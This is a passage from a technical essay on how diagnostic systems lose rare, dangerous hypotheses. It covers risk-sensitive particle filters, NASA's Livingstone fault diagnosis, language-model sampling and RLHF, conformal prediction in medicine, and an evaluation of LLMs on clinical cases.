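Thrun and colleagues prove by induction that this works. Before a step, the particles follow the old risk times the old posterior. Dividing by r(xₜ₋₁) cancels the old risk. The prediction and the ordinary weight then turn the old posterior into the new one. Finally, multiplying by r(xₜ) applies the new risk. Without the division, the factor of 100 would apply again at every step, reaching a million after three.

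The risk function r need only be positive and finite almost everywhere, but a poor choice would fill the memory with unimportant states. Thrun and colleagues define r as the extra cost of having lost track of a state. They make two calculations of the expected future cost of starting in that state. In the first, the estimate of the state is accurate and the controller chooses the lowest-cost action. In the second, the estimate is poor and the controller chooses a mixture of a random action and the worst possible one. Both calculations include a small chance at each step that the estimate changes from accurate to poor or back. The risk is the second cost minus the first.

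If a jammed wheel causes a loss of 10 units when the controller diagnoses it correctly and 110 when it doesn't, its risk is the difference, 100. A fault that ends the mission whatever the controller does may cause a far greater loss, but its risk in this sense is almost zero because tracking it would not help.

### Results on two robots

Thrun and colleagues first tried the method on Pearl, a robot assistant in a home for elderly people in Oakmont, Pennsylvania. Pearl had to stay out of parts of a crowded dining room because it could injure someone there. Its sensors detected obstacles only at a height of 34 cm, so they could not reliably prevent collisions. Using sensor data recorded at dinner time, the researchers gave the filter a wrong position for the robot, as if someone had picked it up and moved it, and counted the readings the filter needed to find the true position. They also counted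 how often a simple planner that always used the most likely position would have crossed a safety boundary. They ran each test 20 times.

| Measure | Ordinary filter | Risk-sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Readings to recover at location A | 120 ± 13.7 | 89.3 ± 12.3 |
| Readings to recover at location B | 301 ± 35.2 | 203 ± 37.6 |
| Readings to recover at location C | 63.2 ± 6.2 | 53.2 ± 7.7 |
| Safety violations | 96.1 ± 14.1 | 57.4 ± 10.3 |

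The risk-sensitive filter led to 40% fewer violations with nearly the same amount of computation, but 57 violations is still a lot for a robot among frail people. The improvement at location C could be due to chance if the ± figures are standard errors, but not if they are the spread between runs. All three locations were in the high-risk area, where the new filter concentrates its particles. This leaves fewer particles for the rest of the building, so the filter probably recovers more slowly there, but Thrun and colleagues did not test this.

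The second experiment simulated Hyperion, a four-wheeled rover. At the 17th step one wheel locks against a rock, and driving it backwards frees it. At the 30th step the gear of another wheel breaks for good. The two faults produce very similar readings. The ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while the risk-sensitive filter's error was practically zero with 1,000 or more. Dearden and colleagues, who report the same experiment in more detail, add that the ordinary filter with 100,000 particles detected the faults slightly late. With fewer particles, its most likely state never changed from "normal". Particles occasionally jumped to a fault state, but it was the wrong one and they were discarded at once. The risk-sensitive filter identified the faults with as few as 100 particles.

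These are large differences, but Thrun and colleagues caution that the data were simulated and that they had tuned the loss function by hand. Because of the hand tuning, the experiment did not test whether their automatic calculation of risk works for fault diagnosis. The drive also lasted only about 40 steps and contained two faults, so it can't show how often a filter with half its particles in fault states would raise a false alarm over months of normal driving. A program that does not divide by the risk would raise a great many false alarms.

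### Getting the fault into the sample

The risk-sensitive weight helps a fault particle survive only after the filter has drawn it. In the predict step, a wheel still jams with a probability of 0.001, so 100 particles usually contain no new fault. Over time, the filter benefits from keeping the occasional fault particle through neutral readings, when an ordinary filter would lose it. But if every reading clearly indicates a healthy rover until a wheel breaks, the old fault particles will have died out, and the filter again depends on drawing a new one by chance.

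*Importance sampling* deals with this by drawing from a different distribution, called the *proposal*, and correcting for the change with weights. If the filter draws a jam with a probability of 10% instead of 0.1%, the chance that none of 100 particles jams falls from 90% to about 0.003%. Each jammed particle gets a weight of 0.001/0.1, or 0.01, and each normal one a weight of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. With ten jammed particles and 90 normal ones, the jammed particles have 0.1% of the total weight, which matches the original probability of a jam.

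This is also not enough by itself. If the next reading is neutral, the ten jammed particles have a combined weight of 0.1 out of 100, so resampling will probably remove all of them. Multiplying their weights by a risk of 100 would leave about nine. A changed proposal makes sure that the fault is among the particles when a reading that points to it arrives, and the risk factor keeps it there if that reading comes later. The drawback is that the filter has fewer particles for normal driving, so it estimates the rover's ordinary position and speed less precisely.

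The filter can also look ahead at the new reading when it chooses its proposal. For each particle, it calculates how probable the reading would be in every possible next state, then draws a state in proportion to that probability times the state's prior probability. In the example where the reading is 200 times as probable after a jam, each particle would enter the jammed state with a probability of 17% instead of 0.1%. Dearden and colleagues describe filters of this kind, which need few particles but have to evaluate every possible transition at every step. This is practical for ten wheel faults but takes a lot of computation for a spacecraft with hundreds of components. Looking ahead by one reading also doesn't help with a fault whose first signs are ambiguous.

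Another of their methods reduces the number of transitions by grouping similar faults. In a simulated six-wheeled rover, a fault in any of the three wheels on one side affects the rover's path in much the same way. The filter first tracks "a fault on the right side" as one state, and divides it into the three wheels only when enough particles have collected there. If a fault has a total probability of 0.001 spread evenly over six wheels, 100 particles have a 1.7% chance per step of including a fault in a given wheel and a 4.9% chance of including a fault on its side. Dearden and colleagues found that this filter was more accurate than an ordinary one when both had few particles. They measured accuracy against a 1,000-particle estimate, which is itself only approximate.

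The grouped filter also follows Cromwell's rule in its reports to the operator, never giving a possible fault a probability of exactly zero. It estimates a state's probability as (n + π)/(N + 1), where n is the number of particles in the state, N is the total number of particles and π is the share of time the machine would spend in that state over the long run. For a fault with a π of 0.001 and no particles among 100, the estimate is about 0.00001. But this estimate comes from the long-run average, so strong evidence of the fault in recent readings would not raise it until a particle enters that state.

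### Livingstone and the reopening of past assumptions

Livingstone, a NASA diagnosis program that flew on the Deep Space One probe in 1999, tracked the most likely states of the spacecraft instead of sampling states at random. When a reading contradicted them, it searched for the most likely failure that would explain the reading. According to a fact sheet from NASA Ames Research Center (2004), the first version could give operators only one candidate diagnosis. Kurien and Nayak describe it as tracking "a small number" of states, so it may have tracked more than it reported.

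A program that tracks only one state can discard the true one. In one example, an electronic driver controls two valves. The program commands the driver to switch on and, because this nearly always works, records it as on and discards the possibility that it has failed. But the driver has failed. The program then commands the valves to open and records them as open, although they never receive the command. When a pump starts, the sensors show pressure at the pump but no flow beyond the valves. A driver failure at this moment wouldn't explain the readings, since open valves would stay open. The only explanation left to the program is that both valves closed spontaneously at the same time.

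If each of these failures has a probability of one in 1,000, the program has chosen a one-in-a-million explanation over a one-in-1,000 explanation. With more valves, the chosen explanation becomes even less likely, but the program has to choose it because it no longer has the true one. Tracking more states makes this error less frequent but doesn't prevent it. Kurien and Nayak show that for any fraction of the possibilities a program tracks, someone can construct a case in which the true one isn't among them.

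The program Livingstone 2 records past commands and the points where something could have failed. Each event has a *rank*, which is 0 for expected behaviour and, in the example, 1 for a failure. The rank of a history, or possible sequence of events, is the sum of its events' ranks. As long as some history of the current rank fits the readings, the program extends it and does little else. When none fits, the program goes back over the record and searches for histories of the next rank.

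In the valve example, the missing flow from the first valve means that either the driver or that valve has failed at some point. The missing flow from the second means that either the driver or the second valve has failed. One driver failure explains both at rank 1, while two valve failures have rank 2, so the program goes back to the start and marks the driver as failed. It can also revise its diagnosis repeatedly. If it commands only the first valve and detects no flow, it may mark that valve as failed. If the second valve then also fails to respond, the program withdraws the first diagnosis and marks the driver as failed instead.

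The slides *Trajectory Representation* explain that if a program copies the whole model at each time step, memory grows in proportion to time and the number of histories to search grows exponentially. Livingstone 2 therefore records only the components that a command affects, and it discards old sensor readings. As a result, it may accept a history that a discarded reading would have contradicted. This shortcut never removes a history that is consistent with the evidence, and later readings can expose the false ones. A second shortcut, which Kurien and Nayak had not yet tested, merges the distant past into a summary of the most likely histories and can lose the true one.

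One test of the program used a 59-component model of a plant for making rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere. After a failure at the 27th step, the program found eight possible histories in 0.19 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. An unrelated failure at the 32nd step ruled out all eight. The program then rediagnosed the entire record in just 0.08 seconds because it had stored the contradictions it found earlier. Repeated failures of the same parts were much harder to diagnose. In another run, when one failure occurred for the fourth time, the program took 174 seconds to generate 2,694 candidates and another 33 seconds to eliminate all but eight. This delay comes when the machine is failing repeatedly and a quick diagnosis matters most.

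Livingstone 2 later flew on Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite. *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*, by Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, reports that the program listed several candidate faults with their relative likelihood, and that tests on board validated 16 of 17 scenarios with simulated faults. In two scenarios, the program began with two candidates and eliminated one after further readings. Over at least 143 days of operation, the equipment it monitored had no real faults, but the program gave two false alarms. In the first, it received a sensor reading without the command that had caused it. In the second, the reading arrived before the command because an overloaded processor had delayed the message. The flight therefore provides more evidence about false alarms than about missed faults. A better method of diagnosis would not have prevented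 these false alarms, because they came from problems in the data supply.

Reopening the past has a more serious limitation for dangerous alternatives, because the program returns to its record only when every explanation it tracks contradicts the readings. As long as a harmless rank 1 explanation fits, the program never generates a disastrous rank 2 one, even if a simple check could tell them apart. Hayden and colleagues confirm that the program has no built-in way to represent how severe a fault is. In medicine this would be a constant problem, because few symptoms strictly contradict heartburn. A symptom checker that reopened its list only after a contradiction would not consider a torn aorta in most patients who had one.

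Ranking also ignores the combined probability of many unlikely histories. Suppose one fault can arise in a single way with a probability of 1%, and another in 30 separate ways with a probability of 0.1% each. The second fault is three times as probable, but a program that compares only the most probable history of each fault ranks the first one higher. Kurien and Nayak accept this because they treat each rank as infinitely less probable than the one before. This approximation is reasonable for machines whose parts rarely fail, but poor when probabilities differ by only a factor of ten and many histories lead to the same fault.

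In *Explanation Constraint Programming for Model-based Diagnosis of Engineered Systems*, Narasimhan, Brownston and Burrows present a successor called Livingstone 3, which can follow several candidates from one time step to the next and accepts continuous measurements such as pressure. They also mention that engineers sometimes give a component an "unknown" fault that permits any behaviour, to cover failures nobody anticipated. The program can never rule this fault out because it fits every reading. It serves the same purpose for a spacecraft as reserving some probability for "other causes".

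### Rare events on the road

Programs that drive cars sample possible futures in a similar way. Before choosing a manoeuvre, the software may draw a few predictions of what each pedestrian and vehicle will do next. If a pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping into the road, a set of 16 predictions will omit that event 85% of the time. A planner designed to avoid the worst predicted outcome does not protect against outcomes missing from the predictions.

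*RAP: Risk-Aware Prediction for Robust Planning* (Nishimura et al., 2022) builds caution into the prediction model instead of the planner. It trains the model to predict high-cost events more often than they really occur. The training adjusts this bias so that the average cost over the biased predictions equals a chosen measure of risk under the original ones, such as the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes. If a collision has a cost of 100 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, a 1% chance of collision gives an ordinary average of 1 and an average of 20 over the worst 5%. The pedestrian would therefore step out in 20% of the biased predictions, and only about 3% of sets of 16 predictions would omit that event.

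The researchers tested the method in a simple simulation and on recorded traffic, and found that it could estimate risk from fewer samples. A car using it will slow down for more pedestrians who stay on the pavement, which is an intended effect of the bias but also a drawback. The method also depends on the software's earlier steps, so it can't help if the program discards a road user's past positions whenever it reclassifies that road user, as Uber's test car did before a fatal crash in 2018.

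*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2019) uses importance sampling inside the planner as well. If a manoeuvre has a 0.1% chance of a collision, and a collision carries a penalty of 10,000, the true average penalty is 10. A planner that simulates 100 futures will find no collision 90% of the time and estimate the average penalty at zero. Most of the remaining times it will find one collision and estimate 100. If it instead samples collisions 10% of the time and gives each a weight of 0.01, it will typically find 7 to 13 collisions and estimate an average penalty of 7 to 13. Both methods are right on average, but the car decides from a single estimate, and the one from ordinary sampling is nearly always badly wrong.

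All these methods need someone to specify the costly events beforehand, so none of them helps with a hazard that nobody modelled.

### Rare answers in language models

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one of them. It can therefore give different answers each time it is asked for the cause of a patient's chest pain. If it answers "aortic dissection" 1% of the time, the chance that 20 attempts all miss it is 0.99^20, or about 82%. It takes 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. Some programs draw several answers and report only the most common, so they discard the rare one even when it appears.

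Many systems also remove unlikely words before drawing one. Suppose the next word decides the diagnosis, and the probabilities are 70% for reflux, 15% for muscle strain, 8% for anxiety, 4% for a rib injury, 2% for angina and 1% for dissection. A common setting, *top-p* sampling, keeps the most likely words, in order, until their combined probability reaches or exceeds a chosen total, and removes the rest. With a total of 95%, it keeps the first four. Angina and dissection then have zero probability, so the system cannot produce them at that point in the text, however many times it tries.

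Another setting, the *temperature*, controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of dissection falls from 1% to about 0.02%, or one answer in 5,200. At a temperature of zero, the system always picks the most likely word. These settings make the text more coherent and the answers more consistent, and they are harmless when the user wants the most likely answer.

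The 1% in this example is how often the model gives an answer, which may differ greatly from the probability that the patient has the disease. A model that almost never names dissection as *the* cause may readily include it if asked for ten causes, and more readily still if asked for dangerous ones. Such a request works somewhat like changing the proposal in a particle filter, because it makes the rare hypothesis likely to appear even if it is unlikely to be true. Unlike importance sampling, it supplies no weight to correct for the change, so the probability of the disease has to come from another source.

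Training can reduce the range of answers before any of these settings apply. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with high rewards. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard form of this method, the best possible model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here R is the answer's average reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

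Suppose that 99% of patients with a certain description have heartburn and 1% have a dissection, and the original model gives the two answers at those rates. The reward is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, so "heartburn" averages 0.99 and "dissection" averages 0.01. With a β of 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the model answering "heartburn" by about 134. The model becomes slightly more accurate, but it now gives the dangerous diagnosis, "dissection", about once in 13,300 attempts instead of once in 100.

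Raising the reward for a correctly identified dissection to 1,000 would cause the opposite failure. Answering "dissection" would then earn 10 on average, and the model would give that answer to virtually every patient with heartburn. No size of reward for a single diagnosis would work here. The right response to a 1% chance of dissection is to name both conditions and arrange a test, so the reward has to apply to the list of diagnoses and the advice.

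Experiments on other tasks support the prediction that training narrows a model's answers. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared models trained with rewards based on human preferences with models trained only to imitate example answers. The models trained with rewards handled unfamiliar inputs better, but their answers were considerably less varied. These results concern the wording and content of summaries and responses to instructions, and a model can vary its wording a great deal while always giving the same diagnosis.

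In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether rare correct answers survive. They gave models mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more with many attempts because they occasionally found solutions that the trained models no longer produced. The number of attempts matters because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

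Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute that the training makes this inevitable. In *ProRL*, they trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, with measures to preserve variety, and it solved some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The two findings are compatible if the loss depends on how developers train a model. In both experiments, though, a program could check whether an answer was correct and reward a rare solution as soon as it appeared. For a patient with chest pain, a rare diagnosis is usually wrong even when the model was right to raise it, so rewarding only the correct diagnosis will tend to teach the model to stop raising rare ones.

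## Statistical guarantees: lists with a limited rate of misses

A particle filter that favours dangerous faults keeps them more often than an ordinary one does, but nobody can say in advance how often it will still lose one. *Conformal prediction*, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, limits how often the true answer is left out. It turns the output of any diagnostic program into a *prediction set*, a list of possible answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses.

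### How the method builds a list

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual procedure. It requires a trained program and some *held-out* cases, which have known answers and were not used in training. Suppose a program gives every patient with chest pain a probability for each diagnosis it covers, and there are 499 held-out patients.

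1. *Score.* For each held-out patient, subtract the probability the program gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A patient with heartburn scores 0.2 if the program gave heartburn 80%. A patient with an aortic dissection scores 0.99 if the program gave dissection 1%. A high score means a bad fit.
2. *Take a quantile.* Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of held-out cases and α is the accepted rate of misses. With 499 patients and an α of 5%, this is the 475th score. Suppose it is 0.97.
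3. *Keep what fits.* For a new patient, list every diagnosis that scores 0.97 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 3%.

The list then contains the true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α. If the new patient comes from the same population as the held-out ones, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined ranking. The score takes one of the lowest 475 places 95% of the time, which puts the true diagnosis on the list.

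This argument holds even if the program's probabilities are wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared programs that screen for eye disease. Lists built from some programs' raw probabilities contained the right answer in between 0% and 37% of cases, and conformal prediction brought that rate much closer to the target. But a poor program needs long lists to meet the guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if its scores are random noise, the list is a random selection of answers just large enough to reach the target.

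The 95% is an average over possible sets of held-out patients. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the guarantee's clinical relevance because a hospital has only one such set and may be unlucky. With 499 held-out patients, the true *coverage* (the share of lists that contain the right answer) will usually be between 93% and 97%. With 99, it could be from about 90% to 98%.

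The guarantee is also an average over new patients, so a doctor can infer little from it about any one list. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of a program that chooses between two answers with 90% coverage. It could reach 90% by listing both answers for 90% of patients and only the wrong answer for the other 10%. A doctor who assumed that a list containing only "benign" was 90% likely to be right would then be wrong every time.

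### Why rare conditions can drop out

Suppose ten of 1,000 patients with chest pain have an aortic tear. Coverage of 95% allows 50 misses, which could include all ten. Coverage of 99% doesn't protect these patients either, because it allows ten misses, and those could be the same ten patients.

The misses are likely to fall on rare conditions because programs tend to give those conditions low probabilities. In the example above, the list leaves out dissection whenever the program gives it a probability below 3%. Mehrtens and colleagues found this pattern in programs that sort photographs of skin into seven conditions. With 500 held-out images, coverage met the target overall, but it was above the target for harmless moles and below it for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports a test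 on 4,900 pneumonia images in which coverage was 90.0% overall, but 84.2% for one class and 92.0% for the other.

The gap can be much wider when there are many rare classes. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) used photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of them rare in the data. Lists with 90% coverage averaged 1.57 names, but for 421 of the species, the lists included the correct name less than half the time.

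### A separate guarantee for each condition

The solution is to calculate a separate threshold for each condition, using only held-out patients who have it. With an α of 1% for aortic tears, at least 99% of patients with a tear will have it on their list, however common other diagnoses are. The accepted rate of misses can differ between conditions. For chest X-rays that show whether a tube or catheter is in the right place, *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) sets a target of including 99% of dangerous findings and 90% of the rest.

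This is, in effect, a guarantee of sensitivity. It does not limit how many patients without a tear also have a tear on their list. It still holds if tears become more or less common, provided that patients who have them still look the same in the data the program receives.

The guarantee requires enough held-out cases of each condition. With 50 cases and an α of 1%, step 2 requires the 51st of 50 scores, which does not exist, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and lists the condition for everybody. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) gives the minimum as 1/α − 1 cases of each condition, which is 19 for a miss rate of 5% and 99 for 1%. The typical British hospital in the model by Thokala and colleagues sees about 8.5 aortic emergencies a year, so it would need nearly 12 years to collect 99. Even then, the threshold is the worst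 score among the 99, and there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1% and a 14% chance that it is above 2%.

Listing a condition for every patient keeps it under consideration. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), on diagnosing Parkinson's disease and similar disorders, does this for any class with too few cases, so coverage for that class is 100% by construction. But a doctor learns nothing about a patient from a disease that appears on every list, and a printed reminder would be just as useful. When Ding and colleagues gave each plant species its own guarantee, no species had coverage below 50%, but the average list had 780 names.

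They propose two compromises. One divides each answer's probability by its prior before comparing it with the threshold, so the list favours answers that the evidence has made more likely. If the evidence raises heartburn from 70% to 80% and dissection from 0.1% to 1%, the ratios are 1.1 and 10, so dissection is listed first. On the plant photographs, this lengthened the average list only from 1.57 names to 2.57, and the number of species with coverage below 50% fell from 421 to 180. The ratio can also be weighted by importance. Extra weight for 33 threatened species improved their coverage, made the lists slightly longer and did not noticeably reduce coverage of the other species. A hospital could give must-not-miss diagnoses extra weight in the same way, but the 90% guarantee applies only to coverage overall, not to any single species or disease.

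The other compromise blends the ordinary threshold with the separate one. Giving the ordinary threshold 1% of the weight cut the average list from 780 names to 7.6. The blend can in theory double the overall miss rate, but coverage stayed close to 90% in practice.

Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees*, guarantee a minimum weighted average of coverage across all conditions, with weights that the user chooses. If aortic tears have half the total weight and the average is at least 95%, the program misses at most 10% of tears. If the conditions with no held-out cases have a combined weight of more than α, every list contains every condition. The user may lower the weights of these conditions after seeing which ones are missing from the data, which shortens the lists but gives up protection for those conditions.

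A system can also pool data from several conditions. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proposes grouping classes with similar scores and calculating one threshold per group. In tests with up to 1,000 classes, this usually gave better results than earlier methods. Classes with too few cases to be matched to a group get the ordinary threshold, so the method doesn't help with the rarest conditions.

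### Making dangerous misses count for more

Conformal prediction counts every miss equally. *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, instead limits the average of a loss that the user defines. The loss must have a maximum, B, and must never rise when a list gets longer. The method chooses the shortest lists for which

(total loss on the n held-out cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

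Adding B amounts to assuming the worst possible loss for the new patient. The new patient's expected loss is then at most α if they resemble the held-out patients.

Suppose a missed tear counts as a loss of 1, any other miss counts as 0.01, and α is 0.002. With 999 held-out patients, the total loss can be at most 1, which allows one missed tear or 100 missed cases of heartburn. If ten of these patients have a tear, the program has to list it for at least nine of them, whereas ordinary 95% coverage would allow it to miss all ten.

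Unlike a separate guarantee, this limit depends on how common tears are. If only one patient in 980 has a tear, missing every tear produces an average loss of about 0.001 per patient, which is within the limit. Someone who copies the weights and the limit from a specialist clinic to a general practice could lose the protection without noticing.

The loss also can't include needless tests, because those increase as lists grow. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a loss can rise with the length of the list, the method may exceed its limit by almost any amount up to the maximum. The method can therefore control missed cases, but the number of false alarms still depends on how well the program tells patients apart.

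In one experiment, a program marked polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of missing 10% of each polyp's area on average. The researchers used 1,000 images to set the program's threshold for marking and 781 to test it. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images into these two groups, the program missed 9.87% on average. A program could meet the same limit by missing one polyp in ten completely and marking the others perfectly, so the way misses are measured matters as much as the guarantee.

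Two recent papers use losses that grow with severity. *CHOIR* (2026), which predicts how badly people are hurt in road crashes, takes its weights from the US government's scale of crash costs. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) uses a loss for a program that questions a patient, counting both a wrong main diagnosis and the omission of other possible diagnoses, with more weight on severe omissions. A question can therefore be worth asking even if the main diagnosis stays the same, because it shows which dangerous alternatives to keep. This addresses the problem of the program that lists dissection at 1% and never asks about it. During the conversation, however, the program has to estimate the loss from its own probabilities, and conformal prediction only adds a margin in case the estimate is too low.

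### From the list to the advice

A program can list melanoma as a possibility and still recommend a routine follow-up, so Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, measure how often patients with a severe condition receive a harmful recommendation. They start from a method that chooses a list and an action together, and add a penalty when the action would be harmful for a severe condition. The penalty grows with the probability the program gives to severe conditions. They then check the result on separate held-out cases. The table shows error rates and list lengths, averaged over ten random divisions of the held-out data, and the number of severe cases available for the check. The last column gives the number needed to confirm an error rate of at most 1%, even if the program made no errors.

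| Images | Severe cases given harmful advice, without penalty | With penalty | Average list | Severe cases available | Severe cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (COVID-19) | 4.68% | 0.54% | 1.7 of 4 labels | 366 | 1,233 |
| Skin lesions | 1.84% | 0.66% | 6.2 of 8 labels | 344 | 1,015 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0% | 0% | 4.4 of 5 labels | 65 | 918 |

The penalty reduced harmful advice on chest X-rays almost ninefold. It also raised the average score of the program's decisions from 0.39 to 1.18 on a scale that Li and Yu drew up with clinicians, where higher scores are worse. Always choosing the safe action would have scored 2.94. These figures depend heavily on the scale. When Li and Yu halved the scores for harmful advice in severe cases, the error rate rose to about 3%. Letting the program refer patients to someone else lowered the average score, but when the score for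 referral was low enough, the program referred everybody.

None of the three programs could be certified at a 1% error rate. At 5%, the chest and skin programs passed overall, and the skin program also passed for melanoma, which had 302 cases. It failed for squamous-cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, although it made no errors on the 42 cases. A program with a true error rate of 5% would still have a 12% chance of making 42 correct recommendations in a row. Li and Yu used a stricter standard than this because they were testing many versions of the program at once, and by that standard the true error rate could be as high as 21.6%. This caution seems right, since a developer might offer a perfect record on a few dozen cases as evidence for a rare disease. All these results come from stored images, and no patient received the advice.

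A list of six out of eight possible skin conditions hardly narrows the diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues sorted their seven conditions into benign and malignant and found that, at high levels of coverage, most lists contained both kinds. They call such lists uninformative. A list that includes both a mole and a melanoma may still be useful, because a dangerous disease can be worth testing for even when it is very unlikely. But if almost every patient gets such a list, acting on the lists means testing almost everyone. In *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, a study of narrowing in the spine, one method reached 100% coverage by listing all four grades of severity for every patient. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared a program's lists for images of cervical cells with those of several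 experts, and found that the program's lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

### New patients and unknown diseases

All these guarantees assume that new patients resemble the held-out ones. Mehrtens and colleagues trained programs to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics, then tested them on images from two others. Coverage fell below the target, and the guarantee also failed when they changed the proportion of images with tumours. Resetting the threshold with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee. A hospital could do the same for common conditions, but it would again have to wait years for enough cases of a rare one.

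Statistical corrections for a change of population don't always work. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a program that sorts pancreatic cancers into two types reached only about 85% on a new group of patients, even with a correction, when the target was 95%.

Coverage can also vary with the kind of question. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applied conformal prediction to language models answering multiple-choice medical questions, with a target coverage of 90%. On diagnosis questions, coverage was 85% for Llama 3.1, 90% for OpenBioLLM and 95% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.1 to 1.4 answers per list. These models are now old, and the test was easier than real diagnosis in that the right answer was always among the options.

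A real patient may have a disease the program can't name. That disease never appears on a list, and developers usually leave patients who have it out of the held-out cases. Suppose 3% of a clinic's patients have such a disease. A guarantee of 95% for the other 97% then means coverage of only about 92% for the whole clinic, and zero for the 3%. The list is sometimes empty because no answer fits well enough, which can serve as a warning. The pancreatic cancer program treated an empty list as a reason for *abstention* (declining to answer). That could work like the reserve for "other causes", but a program whose probabilities have to add up to 100% may instead assign a high probability to a familiar disease that the patient doesn't have.

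## Tests on medical cases: what language models leave out

Researchers can test whether a language model would think of the right diagnosis by itself by giving it a written case, called a *vignette*, and asking an open question. A multiple-choice test can't show this. Asking for possible diagnoses shows which hypotheses the model generates, letting it choose tests shows which ones it would check, and asking how soon the patient should see a doctor shows whether its advice fits the dangers it has named. Pruning is harder to observe, because a model doesn't have to write down the hypotheses it drops.

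### Lists that fail for one missing diagnosis

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case describes a patient and then asks in turn about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Every model worked through every case three times, which produced 16,254 answers.

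Mass General Brigham, the researchers' hospital group, announced the results in a press release titled *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. It said that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues write only that these failure rates "often" exceeded 80%.

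The failure rate is the share of answers that did not get full credit. Readers of the Manual answer its questions by selecting every option that applies. The models answered in their own words, and medical students matched each answer to the options. An answer got full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A list with five of the six correct diagnoses therefore failed, as did a complete list with one incorrect diagnosis added.

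Rao and colleagues also report an accuracy score, which appears to give partial credit. A commentary on the website Peter Attia MD puts it at about 75% for the differential diagnosis. The same answers can produce both this score and a high failure rate. Suppose a question has six options and a model gets each one right 75% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all six right only 18% of the time, so it fails 82% of the questions.

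A question about the final diagnosis presumably has a single right answer, which leaves fewer ways to lose full credit, so part of the gap between the two kinds of question comes from the scoring. Some of the gap seems real, because the accuracy score was also lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, by about 21 percentage points in the researchers' statistical analysis.

The failure rate has a more serious drawback as a measure of how often models miss dangerous conditions, because it treats an extra diagnosis like a missing one. A model fails if it leaves out an aortic dissection that the answer key includes, and it also fails if it adds one that the key doesn't include. Missing a trivial condition also counts as much as missing a fatal one. The study measures whether models generate the right hypotheses, which is the first of the four points at which a program can lose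 one, but not how often the lost hypothesis was dangerous.

Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". Their scores don't establish this, though it may be true, because a model whose lists were too long would fail in the same way. The models also received the next part of each case regardless of their earlier answers, so a model that left the true disease off its first list could still name it once the test results appeared. In a hospital, those results might not exist, because nobody would have ordered the test.

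The researchers also combine a model's accuracy on the five kinds of question into one score. They plot each accuracy on its own axis, join the points into a pentagon and divide its area by that of the pentagon for perfect accuracy. The models score between 0.64 and 0.78, which looks much worse than their overall accuracy of 81% to 90%. Most of the difference arises because area grows with the square of length, so a model with 88% accuracy on every axis would score 0.77. The combined score ranks the models almost exactly as plain accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.98.

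The test probably understated what the models can do, because the researchers switched off web search and the optional reasoning settings. But the cases are public and may have been in some models' training data, which could have raised their scores. The researchers also didn't compare the models with doctors. Peter Attia MD describes a study by Brodeur and colleagues that did, in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, matched or exceeded doctors in six experiments. One of these used real emergency department records, and the model's advantage was largest at triage, when the least information was available. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models fail whenever the diagnosis is still uncertain.

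### Naming the danger and advising the patient to wait

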